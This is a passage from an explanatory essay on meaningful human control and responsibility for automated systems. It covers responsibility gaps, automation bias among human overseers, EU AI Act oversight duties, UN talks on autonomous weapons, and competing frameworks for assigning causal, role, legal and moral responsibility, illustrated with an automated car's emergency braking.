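Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio instead rank reasons by how closely they influence a system's behaviour. In their example, Lucy wants to drive manually, and her car lets her. When she fails to slow down for an obstruction, the car takes over, because her immediate wish now conflicts with the more distant aim of safety. The rule works well for Lucy, but Kozlovski doubts that we can put every reason on one scale. He imagines an officer deciding how to deal with soldiers who have mutinied over their pay. Software could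 assign weights to justice, deterrence and reconciliation and calculate a "best" response, but the weights would be invented.

The problem also affects tracing. If an AI system recommends giving an organ to patient A, a doctor may have to explain why patient B didn't get it. A list of facts in A's favour shows only that A was an acceptable choice. This may be enough to show that nobody discriminated against B, but it doesn't explain why the system recommended A over B.

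Kozlovski mentions several possible replies without endorsing any. A system could decline to recommend anything in such cases, though this would make it much less useful if such cases are common. Designers could choose one of several reasonable ways of making a vague standard precise. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggests that people can give themselves a new reason to choose an option by committing to it.

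Chang's idea suits the braking car better than abstention does, because a car that makes no decision still has to move or stop. Suppose braking harder slightly reduces the risk of killing the child but greatly increases the risk of a neck injury to the driver behind. Reasonable people may disagree about how hard the car should brake. A regulator or manufacturer can commit to one answer in advance, and we can then ask whether the car follows it and who chose it. Braking that hard for a plastic bag would still be wrong. The objection shows only that tracking doesn't require a single correct response, not that systems can ignore reasons altogether.

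### Are there really responsibility gaps?

Tracing is meant to prevent responsibility gaps, but philosophers disagree about whether these gaps exist. Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that the makers of a learning machine can't predict what it will do once it has learned from experience, so they lack the control that would make it fair to blame them.

Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons in 2007. The programmers may have warned that the weapon would sometimes attack the wrong target, the commander doesn't choose its targets, and nobody can meaningfully punish a machine. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical, because fighting a war justly requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths.

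In a responsibility gap, even an investigator who knew all the facts would find nobody responsible for the harm. In the problem of many hands, several people are responsible, but it is hard to say how responsible each one is. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), which denies that autonomous systems necessarily create gaps, illustrates the problem of many hands with the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had made further mistakes.

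Other sceptics think the ordinary concepts of negligence and recklessness cover most of the supposed gaps. *In the loop, out of sync* (2026) attributes this view to Sebastian Köhler and colleagues. The view is a good reply to much of Matthias's argument. An engineer who cannot predict which stop will end in a collision may still know that untested emergency braking could cause one. She can also be blamed for choosing to release a machine she knows is unpredictable.

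Daniel Tigard argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021) that responsibility takes several forms, so when one is absent, others can remain. In *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), Peter Königs asks when responsibility gaps are supposed to occur and why they would matter. He considers two main worries and finds neither convincing. The first is that gaps would have bad consequences, and the second is that they would violate the rules of just conduct in war.

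A case that Kozlovski takes from Kevin Baum and colleagues shows what these replies may miss. Herbert, a hiring manager, rejects an applicant called April on the advice of an accredited AI system. The system is biased against black women, but Herbert has good reason to trust it and can't see how it reached its recommendation. He doesn't seem blameworthy, and he can't explain to April why he rejected her. The supplier may be to blame for the bias, but April still can't get an explanation unless someone there can reconstruct the recommendation.

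Khomkhunsorn (2025) argues in *Meaningful Human Control and Responsibility Gaps in AI* that philosophers have worried too much about gaps in blame. He considers it more urgent to close gaps in accountability and in what he calls active responsibility, which is roughly forward-looking responsibility.

Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp would drop the term "responsibility gap". In *The Risks of Autonomous Machines* (2023), they argue that a harm caused by an autonomous machine may be blameless, in which case no blame is missing. Otherwise, the blame falls indirectly on people such as designers, manufacturers or regulators. They see the real problem as a "control gap", which exists when a machine poses more risk than is morally acceptable.

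The control gap is a better concept for designers, because they can look for one before anyone is hurt. If our car brakes hard for every plastic bag, it needs fixing whether or not anyone would be to blame for a collision. But somebody still has to decide how much risk is acceptable. A machine can also meet that standard and still leave people like April without an explanation, so closing control gaps doesn't remove the need for tracing.

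### Does control require a causal share?

Douer and Meyer hold that a person has meaningful control only if she has a real share of causal responsibility, which they measure with the ResQu model. On the tracking view, someone who rarely intervenes may still be in control because the system responds to her reasons.

Suppose a woman sets her thermostat to 20 degrees in October and doesn't touch it all winter. The thermostat's readings fully determine when the heating comes on, so her share of causal responsibility under ResQu is 0. Yet the heating does what she wants and would change if she turned the dial. The winter's records don't show that it would change, because she never changed her mind. A lodger who kept switching the heating on and off at random would have a high share, but the heating would no longer respond to anybody's reasons.

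ResQu is more informative about the person at the controls. The dairy operator who obeys every alert has a share of 0, which correctly indicates that he won't catch a false one, so a regulator would be mistaken to count him as a safeguard. The tracking view is right that the factory may still control its containers through the design of the sensors. But a sensor that short-circuits no longer follows anyone's reasons for flushing a container. The factory's control then depends on somebody who understands the fault and can act on it, for example by requiring a call to the supervisor after a suspicious alert.

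Douer and Meyer are right that control requires some human causal influence. The thermostat follows the woman's reasons because she set it, and a structural causal model that included her setting as a variable would show its effect. ResQu leaves out this effect because it takes the machine's settings as given. The influence can therefore come from a designer or an owner, and it doesn't require an operator to override the system often.

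A supervisor who never overrides a machine might agree with it every time, or she might have stopped paying attention. Her record looks the same in both cases until the machine makes a mistake. Airport security managers address this by inserting fake images of weapons into X-ray scans and checking whether screeners notice them. Companies could test the people who supervise other automated systems in a similar way.

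### Do human overseers catch machine errors?

In similar experiments, people often miss the errors. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases and advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the advice on three cases contained deliberate errors. These doctors averaged 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for those who received correct advice. All 44 doctors had been trained to use AI and were free to ignore the advice. The experiment was small and used no real patients, but it suggests that training doesn't reliably protect people from bad advice.

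Hiring is closer to Herbert's case. In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson and colleagues (2025) asked 528 people to choose between job candidates with or without recommendations from an AI system. When the system favoured candidates of a particular race, participants favoured them too in up to 90% of cases. Many participants had no professional stake in the decision, so experienced recruiters might do better.

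Experience seems to help people resist wrong advice from an automated system. In a 2023 study of 27 radiologists by Dratsch and colleagues, an AI system suggested how to classify mammograms, and some of its suggestions were deliberately wrong. The least experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For the most experienced, the figures were 82% and 46%.

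Relying on a machine may also weaken the abilities an overseer needs. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied Polish clinics that had introduced AI to help doctors find precancerous growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, doctors found at least one growth in 28% of patients before its introduction and 22% afterwards. The researchers didn't assign doctors to use AI at random, so other changes may explain some of the drop.

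A radiologist who corrects 46% of a machine's errors prevents some mistakes, but to judge whether she improves the results overall, we also need to know how often she overrules the machine when it is right. Some inspectors in Douer and Meyer's study overruled an accurate system so often when it was right that they would have done better to copy it. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) analysed 106 experiments and found that people and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. But when people alone did better than the AI alone, the combination tended to beat both. This supports the earlier conclusion that a human contributes most when she has knowledge the machine lacks.

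Overseers who miss an error are likely to be blamed for it. *In the loop, out of sync* reports two experiments with 780 participants about a hospital patient who dies after an AI system wrongly gives them low priority. Participants judged the nurse operating the system about equally responsible whether it needed her approval or she could only step in when necessary. Their ratings of her were very different when she had neither role.

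The second experiment also varied whether the system met the tracking and tracing conditions. This made no significant difference to how responsible participants considered the nurse, but they held the hospital's IT staff and board slightly more responsible when the conditions weren't met.

### What Article 14 requires

The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used for hiring and for deciding who gets a loan. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Oversight must be proportionate to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

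The people assigned to oversee a system must be able to:

- understand its abilities and limits well enough to notice when something is wrong
- stay aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or ignore or reverse its output
- stop it safely.

For most systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

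These duties come close to the tracing condition and to the requirement that responsibility match ability and authority. But they concern what overseers can do, not how many errors those overseers catch. The doctors in Pakistan had training and the freedom to disagree, yet those who received bad advice did worse. Regulators who want effective oversight will have to ask for evidence that overseers notice errors, such as results from tests with planted mistakes.

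Article 14 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, came into force in July 2026 and postponed this to 2 December 2027 for systems classed as high-risk because of their use, such as hiring and credit scoring. For AI in regulated products such as medical devices, the date is now 2 August 2028.

The article doesn't apply directly to our braking car, because the EU regulates vehicles mainly through separate rules for approving them. The Act also excludes systems used only for military purposes, so it doesn't cover the weapons that started the debate.

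### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

Countries have discussed those weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* dates the first mandate for these talks to 2013, and informal expert meetings followed from 2014 to 2016. A later group of government experts had until the end of 2026 to formulate elements of a possible agreement. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on LAWS in March 2026*, it had to work by consensus and without prejudging whether the agreement would be binding.

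Support for a treaty grew during the year. WILPF, a women's peace organisation, reported that the number of states wanting to begin negotiations on the basis of the group's draft text rose from over 40 at the start of the March session to over 70 by the end of the week. The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript.

The treaty's members then met in Geneva in November, where Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on limiting machines that can kill without human control. About 100 countries supported binding rules, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Because the convention works by consensus, a single country can block a decision. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold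 a machine accountable’* that Russia blocked formal negotiations.

WFTV's *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* reports that the meeting ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to make it binding. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had wanted treaty negotiations to begin in 2026.

Negotiators also haven't settled on a term for the control they want. They use both "meaningful human control" and "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Reaching Critical Will reported that one delegation, at a discussion of the draft text before the March session, wanted to ban systems that don't allow for one or the other.

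Whichever term they choose, they will have to say what it requires. Calvert describes three policies proposed by Daniele Amoroso and Guglielmo Tamburrini: confining a weapon to limits set by a person, leaving all critical decisions to a person, or having people monitor the weapon constantly and intervene when necessary. None of these alone is enough to satisfy the tracking and tracing conditions. A weapon confined to one valley may be unable to distinguish soldiers from shepherds, and an operator who monitors it may not know about this limitation.

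## What would a shared framework for responsibility have to contain?

A car can pass one profession's test of responsibility and fail another's. Suppose our automated car brakes for the child at 7 m/s². The sample values given earlier for Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) allow braking at up to 8 m/s², so the car isn't responsible if the driver behind hits it. But if it brakes just as hard for plastic bags, it ignores people's reasons for stopping gently, so it isn't under meaningful human control. A court might also find it defective, because people don't expect a car to brake that hard for litter. An engineer who reports that the car "was not responsible" is right by her own field's test, but a lawyer or a philosopher could easily misread her.

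The argument for a shared framework is that it could prevent misunderstandings like this one. George and colleagues want road users, carmakers, traffic designers and regulators to share a framework for traffic, and they offer FeAR and its default action, the Move de Rigueur, as a step towards it. They think well-designed defaults would help people and automated cars form compatible models of each other. For example, a driver who knows that automated cars brake hard for children can leave a longer gap when following one. But default actions help only with causal responsibility, and these groups also need to discuss duties, blame and compensation.

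### The Dagstuhl seminar

Thirty-four researchers met in March 2024 at Schloss Dagstuhl, a German computer science centre, to start work on a broader framework. They included Halpern, Chockler and Beckers, along with roboticists, software engineers and philosophers. In *Trustworthiness and Responsibility in AI*, Belle, Chockler and colleagues describe the aim as a method for building "quantifiable responsibility and verifiable correctness" into every stage of software development.

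The organisers also wanted to help regulators turn vague rules into rules that a machine can interpret. They asked what would be lost in the process, and whether regulators, developers and ordinary users need different kinds of analysis. Belle and colleagues list these among the seminar's open questions and say the discussions only partly answered them.

Expressing the rule "keep a safe distance" as a number loses some of what the rule covers. RSS gives a figure, such as 34 metres at 72 km/h, but a sensible driver leaves extra room behind a learner, and the formula has no term for that. The figure also depends on a judgment, not visible in the number itself, about how hard we can expect the rear driver to brake.

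In a talk at the seminar, Halpern warned that adding up everyone's expected harm can give inappropriate answers. Suppose one braking policy gives each of 1,000 drivers a 0.1% chance of a neck injury, and another is certain to injure one particular driver. Both policies have the same expected total of one injury, but most people would object much more to the second. A shared framework would therefore have to record how a risk is spread as well as how large it is.

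The seminar brought together several disciplines, but all the participants came from universities and research organisations. It did not include the carmakers, regulators and road users whom George and colleagues want to involve.

### "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O"

Porter and colleagues have the most developed vocabulary. In the 2025 version of their framework, every claim about responsibility takes the form "Actor A is responsible for Occurrence O", and users have to specify the actor, the sense of "responsible", and the occurrence.

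The actor is an AI system, an individual or an institution. The occurrence is a decision, an action, an omission or a consequence. An asterisk marks the decisions, actions and omissions of AI systems, so "Action\*" means something a machine did. Porter and colleagues hold that AI systems can't be morally responsible, because they can't choose to act differently, or legally responsible, because no legal system treats them as legal persons. The asterisk therefore reminds investigators that they must keep looking for the people and institutions behind the machine.

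"Is responsible for" has the four senses mentioned earlier, each with its own test:

- Causal: the actor's conduct passes the NESS test described earlier.
- Role: the actor had a task, a moral duty or a legal duty. The role should be clear, suited to the context, achievable and compatible with the actor's other duties.
- Liability: the actor meets the legal conditions, such as those for negligence.
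- Moral: the occurrence is attributable to the actor if the actor caused it, could practically have avoided causing it and could have foreseen it. The actor is also accountable, and so deserves blame, if it fell short of a moral duty or an expected standard of care.

In the diagrams, labelled arrows connect actors to occurrences. Users start with the harm, draw the causal links, and then add roles, liability and moral responsibility.

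Porter and colleagues demonstrate this with an imaginary crewless ship. A remote operator sees that it is about to hit another ship, but the connection fails before she can steer it away. The ship's AI system takes over and can't identify the other ship in time, partly because nobody has cleaned the salt off its cameras. The ships collide and several sailors die. The operator's failure to steer isn't attributable to her because she had lost control of the ship. But if she could have warned the other crew and didn't, users can add that as a separate occurrence for which she may be to blame.

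### The braking car in this notation

To apply the notation to the braking car, suppose that the engineer skipped the test of emergency stops with traffic close behind, that the test would have led her to soften the braking, and that the driver behind was following too closely. The collision is the consequence, and each actor in the table helped cause it.

| Actor | Occurrence | Role | Liability for the collision | Moral responsibility for the collision |
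|---|---|---|---|---|
| Child (individual) | Action 1: walks onto the road | None that matters here | Very unlikely | No, if too young to foresee it |
| Car (AI system) | Action\*1: brakes abruptly | Task of avoiding collisions | Impossible | Impossible |
| Engineer (individual) | Omission 1: skips the test | Duty to test the brakes | Possible, for negligence | Yes, if she could have run the test and foreseen the danger |
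| Carmaker (institution) | Decision 1: releases the car | Legal duty to take care | Possible, for negligence or a defective product | Yes, if its managers could have foreseen the danger and delayed the release |
| Driver behind (individual) | Action 2: follows too closely | Legal duty to keep a safe distance | Likely, for negligence | Yes, unless he has an excuse |

With this notation, we can easily see what a new fact changes. If the engineer asked to run the test but her manager cancelled it to meet a deadline, she may no longer meet the control condition, and we would add the manager's decision as another occurrence. Her role would also be badly designed, because she couldn't both test the brakes properly and meet the deadline.

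The case also reveals weaknesses in the framework. Porter and colleagues assume that every person has the mental capacities that responsibility requires, but a small child lacks them. The framework can excuse a child who couldn't foresee the collision, but it doesn't clearly account for one who is old enough to know the danger but too young to control an impulse. Porter and colleagues also treat causation as necessary for liability. They mention vicarious liability but leave it out of their conditions, so the firm that employs the driver behind may be liable without appearing in the table.

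The framework also doesn't measure how much each actor contributed. All five are causes, and a court that wanted to divide the damages would need another measure. Porter and colleagues say their diagrams could support a discussion of degrees, but don't choose a way to calculate them.

### Finding neglected roles before an accident

Several of the same researchers at the University of York have developed a method for finding problems with roles in advance. In *What's my role?*, Ryan, Porter and colleagues (2024) draw models that link actors, occurrences and resources from development through to use. Reviewers then check the links using guidewords, short prompts about how a role might fail.

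Ryan and colleagues adapted the guidewords from earlier methods for conventional critical systems. Some of the earlier prompts would work well for the braking test:

| Guideword | What might go wrong |
|---|---|
| Unassigned | Nobody has the job of testing stops with traffic close behind |
| Duplicated | Two teams have the job, and each assumes the other has done it |
| Not communicated | The engineer finds the defect, but the manager who approves the car never hears about it |
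| Late | The company runs the test after it has sold the car |
| Never | The manager cancels the test |

Ryan and colleagues tried their method on an AI tool that predicts further illnesses in people with diabetes, and on the 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, in which an automated Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg. Only the safety driver was convicted of a crime. Yet Porter and colleagues point out that the official investigation also criticised the company's safety culture, the safeguards in the car and a lack of engineers with the right safety knowledge.

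A model of roles might have exposed some of these problems before the crash. The retrospective analysis can't show that it would have, because the researchers already had the investigation's findings. Ryan and colleagues also accept that nobody can document every decision that affects safety, so a team that overlooks a danger may leave the relevant role out of its model.

### What an overseer needs

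Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the person who supervises an AI system. They assume that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. Suppose she supervises a fleet of automated delivery vans from an office:

- Causal power: she can stop a van or otherwise prevent the harm. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option".
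- Epistemic access: she knows enough to recognise a danger and choose a suitable response.
- Self-control: she can decide what to do and carry it out. She fails this condition if the job is so dull that anyone's mind would wander.
- Fitting intentions: she wants to prevent harm. She might not if her bonus depended on keeping the vans moving.

Sterz and colleagues think the first three conditions are together enough for moral responsibility. The valve operator who noticed a fault and deliberately left the valve open may have met all three and so been responsible for the explosion, but she was not an effective overseer because she lacked fitting intentions.

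Causal power differs from the share of responsibility that ResQu measures. An overseer who could stop a van but never needs to has causal power, though her ResQu share may be 0. If a company reported only that its overseers had "control", a regulator wouldn't know whether that meant they could intervene or that they often did.

Epistemic access is hard to check in advance. Sterz and colleagues say that an overseer has it if she knows enough to achieve her objectives. This standard is reasonable, but it means a training certificate can't show that she meets it, though a test with planted errors might.

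*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) adds advice for interface designers, based on workshops and research into what makes jobs satisfying. It suggests that people who find oversight motivating are more likely to have the right intentions, though designers can't stop someone with bad intentions from doing the job badly.

### Machines that reason about responsibility

*Reasoning About Responsibility in Autonomous Systems* (Yazdanpanah, Gerding and colleagues, 2022) is a research agenda for AI systems that themselves reason about responsibility, so most of what it describes doesn't exist yet.

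Part of the agenda is about preventing failures and harm. If only one of three software agents can update a record, nobody can correct it if that agent fails. Giving a second agent the same job is less efficient but makes the system more resilient. Yazdanpanah and colleagues suggest using degrees of responsibility to find such weak points. They also want each agent to treat the responsibility it would bear for a harm as a drawback when it chooses what to do.

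The framework would also have to cover past harms that several agents caused. In a well-known example of overdetermination, one enemy poisons a traveller's water and another empties the canteen, and the traveller dies of thirst in the desert. Yazdanpanah and colleagues want tools that use a group's responsibility to determine each member's degree of responsibility, even in harder cases, such as a surgical operation that goes wrong when robots acted alone for some of the time and under a surgeon's control for the rest.

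Yazdanpanah and colleagues also want agents to cope with conflicting norms. An automated car taking a patient to hospital may have to choose between breaking the speed limit and arriving too late. They would represent several ethical theories and produce a set of rankings of norms, rather than impose a single ranking. This reflects moral disagreement more accurately, but the car still needs a rule for choosing between the rankings in time to act.

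### Eight requirements

These proposals, and the problems with the measures described earlier, suggest eight requirements for a shared framework.

A shared framework needs a common vocabulary, because researchers use the same words to mean different things. Yazdanpanah and colleagues call an agent accountable if it can be held to account for failing to complete a task it was given, so an automated van could be accountable for a late parcel. Porter and colleagues use "accountable" to mean deserving of blame, which rules out the van. Yazdanpanah and colleagues also use both "responsibility gap" and "responsibility void" for cases where a group is responsible but its members' shares are unclear, whereas many philosophers use "responsibility gap" for cases where nobody is responsible.

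Whoever calculates a responsibility score should state which default action they used as the baseline, who chose it, and why. Otherwise they can decide the result in advance, because the same driver can be rated assertive or courteous depending on the default action. George and colleagues suggest that software could generate the defaults automatically. This might prevent defaults from conflicting, but a pedestrian would still want to know why the software gave cars priority.

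The framework has to assess groups as well as individuals, because scoring agents individually can leave no one responsible, as happens with FeAR when two cars block the same escape route. It also has to avoid blaming everyone nearby.

A framework limited to the last few seconds before the collision will favour people who made their mistakes earlier, such as the manager who cancelled the braking test. A shared framework therefore has to cover earlier decisions, but it also needs a limit, since we could trace the collision back to whoever hired the manager. A reasonable limit is the last person who had a duty to deal with the risk. Investigators can go further back if nobody had that duty and somebody should have assigned it.

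Requiring knowledge and control for blame protects people who couldn't have foreseen or prevented a harm. The conditions Sterz and colleagues set for an overseer closely match those Porter and colleagues use to judge people after an accident. A company could check these conditions before it assigns someone to oversee a system, and investigators could check them again after an accident. If the stop button never worked, both should find that the overseer lacked control, and the company can't reasonably blame her for a failure it should have found itself.

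Without suitable records, investigators may hold whoever was nearest to the harm responsible. Yazdanpanah and colleagues argue that recording everything would be too expensive and that formal methods can identify the minimum record needed. But that minimum depends on which measure of responsibility investigators use. FeAR needs everyone's positions and movements at one moment, ResQu needs a long history of alarms and responses, and the diagrams need to show who approved what. Companies therefore have to know which measures investigators will use before deciding what to record.

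Tests against real cases would show whether a method works on examples its inventors didn't choose. Several teams could apply it separately to the same accident file to see whether they agree and whether they miss causes that a full investigation found. The York role models come closest to this kind of test, because Ryan and colleagues used them to analyse a real accident.

People also need a way to contest a result, because otherwise someone could lose her job or her compensation over a mistaken score. A driver who gets a FeAR score of 0.7 should be able to see the baseline, correct the data and propose a different model. Someone with the power to change the result should have to respond to her.

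The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave a reason for this requirement at the Dagstuhl seminar. She argued that responsibility for AI is a set of practices that make the powerful answer to the people they affect, rather than a fact to be discovered. She pointed out that societies had to build such practices for steamboats and consumer finance too. A discussion group at the seminar listed "AI Ombudsperson" as a possible future job, but Belle and colleagues don't describe how a complaint would work.

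The table compares the proposals. A dash means that the requirement isn't a central part of the proposal.

| Requirement | FeAR | Research agenda on responsibility reasoning | "A is responsible for O" | York role models | Conditions for oversight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common vocabulary | Causal sense only | Partly | Yes | Yes | For oversight only |
| Open baseline | Stated, but not who chooses it | Partly, through ranked norms | Partly, through duties | Partly, through roles | – |
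| Groups | Yes, in a later version | Planned | Institutions only | Institutions only | – |
| Time | One moment only | Planned | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Knowledge and control | No | Planned | Yes | Partly | Yes |
| Records | – | Planned | Partly | Yes, for roles | – |
| Real cases | Simulations | None | Mainly an imaginary ship | One accident and one medical tool | Comparison with the EU's AI Act |
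| Contesting results | – | – | – | – | – |

No proposal meets every requirement, but the proposals fit together fairly well. FeAR could supply degrees of responsibility for the diagrams, the models of roles could identify duties, and the oversight conditions could show whether a supervisor had a fair chance of preventing harm. The largest gap is in the last row of the table.

### The case against one framework

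Different purposes may need different concepts of responsibility. Porter and colleagues count anyone who was a cause, however minor, which suits an investigator who doesn't want to miss anything but not an insurer who has to divide the costs. Sterz and colleagues likewise accept that their account of effective oversight depends on its purpose, and that someone more interested in accuracy or liability might define effective oversight differently.

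Some purposes also conflict. Ryan and colleagues want staff to report mistakes without fear of blame, so that everyone can learn from them. They also want role models to form part of a safety case, a documented argument that a system is acceptably safe. A court may later examine the safety case, so an engineer may be reluctant to write down that she skipped a test. This is a good reason to keep safety investigations separate from lawsuits, as Britain's law on automated vehicles does.

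A common vocabulary can also settle disputed questions by definition. Porter and colleagues rule out moral responsibility for AI systems. Most philosophers agree, but Beckers wrote his definition of moral responsibility so that an AI system could meet it. If regulators adopted the diagrams, they would have no way to represent his view.

A single number would be worse, because it would tend to shift blame onto whoever is easiest to measure. A car's log may record to a fraction of a second when the driver touched the brake, but contain nothing about the meeting where a manager cancelled the test. A score based on that log could leave out the manager's role. Porter and colleagues describe a similar tendency in the law. After their imaginary shipwreck, a lawyer might pursue whoever made or maintained the cameras, because it would be much harder to trace the AI system's failure to anyone.

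### Coordinating measures without merging them

These objections are strong against a framework that produces a single score or definition of responsibility, but weaker against one that coordinates several measures used for different purposes. Doctors similarly record a patient's temperature and blood pressure on the same chart without combining them into one number.

For the braking car, the equivalent of the chart would be a shared case file listing the actors, the events, when each event happened, and what nobody knows. An engineer could use it to calculate FeAR scores and state her baseline. A court could ask what would have happened if the carmaker had run the test, and an ethics panel could ask what the engineer knew and whether she could have insisted on the test. They might reach different conclusions, but each could see whether the others disagreed about the facts, the baseline or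 the kind of responsibility. The file would also show that the record of the cancelled test is missing, which a single score would hide.

Investigators could include the car's data and the timeline in the file but keep confidential what employees told them about their own mistakes. That would protect honest reporting, but it would sometimes leave an injured person without useful evidence. Lawmakers would have to decide how much loss of evidence is acceptable.

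The framework also doesn't need to settle whether machines can be morally responsible. It could let users record that the car is responsible under one theory but not under another, as Yazdanpanah and colleagues do with their rankings of norms. But it can't allow a company to use the first theory to avoid paying compensation.

Coordination is harder when the measures support different actions. Engineers might want to remove an overseer whose ResQu share is close to 0, while the company's lawyers want to keep her so that somebody is answerable. Removing her could be a mistake if she is valuable in rare emergencies, and so could keeping her if she is there only to take the blame. The company should first find out whether she meets the four conditions for effective oversight. If she doesn't, it should change the job until she can meet them or stop presenting her as a safeguard.
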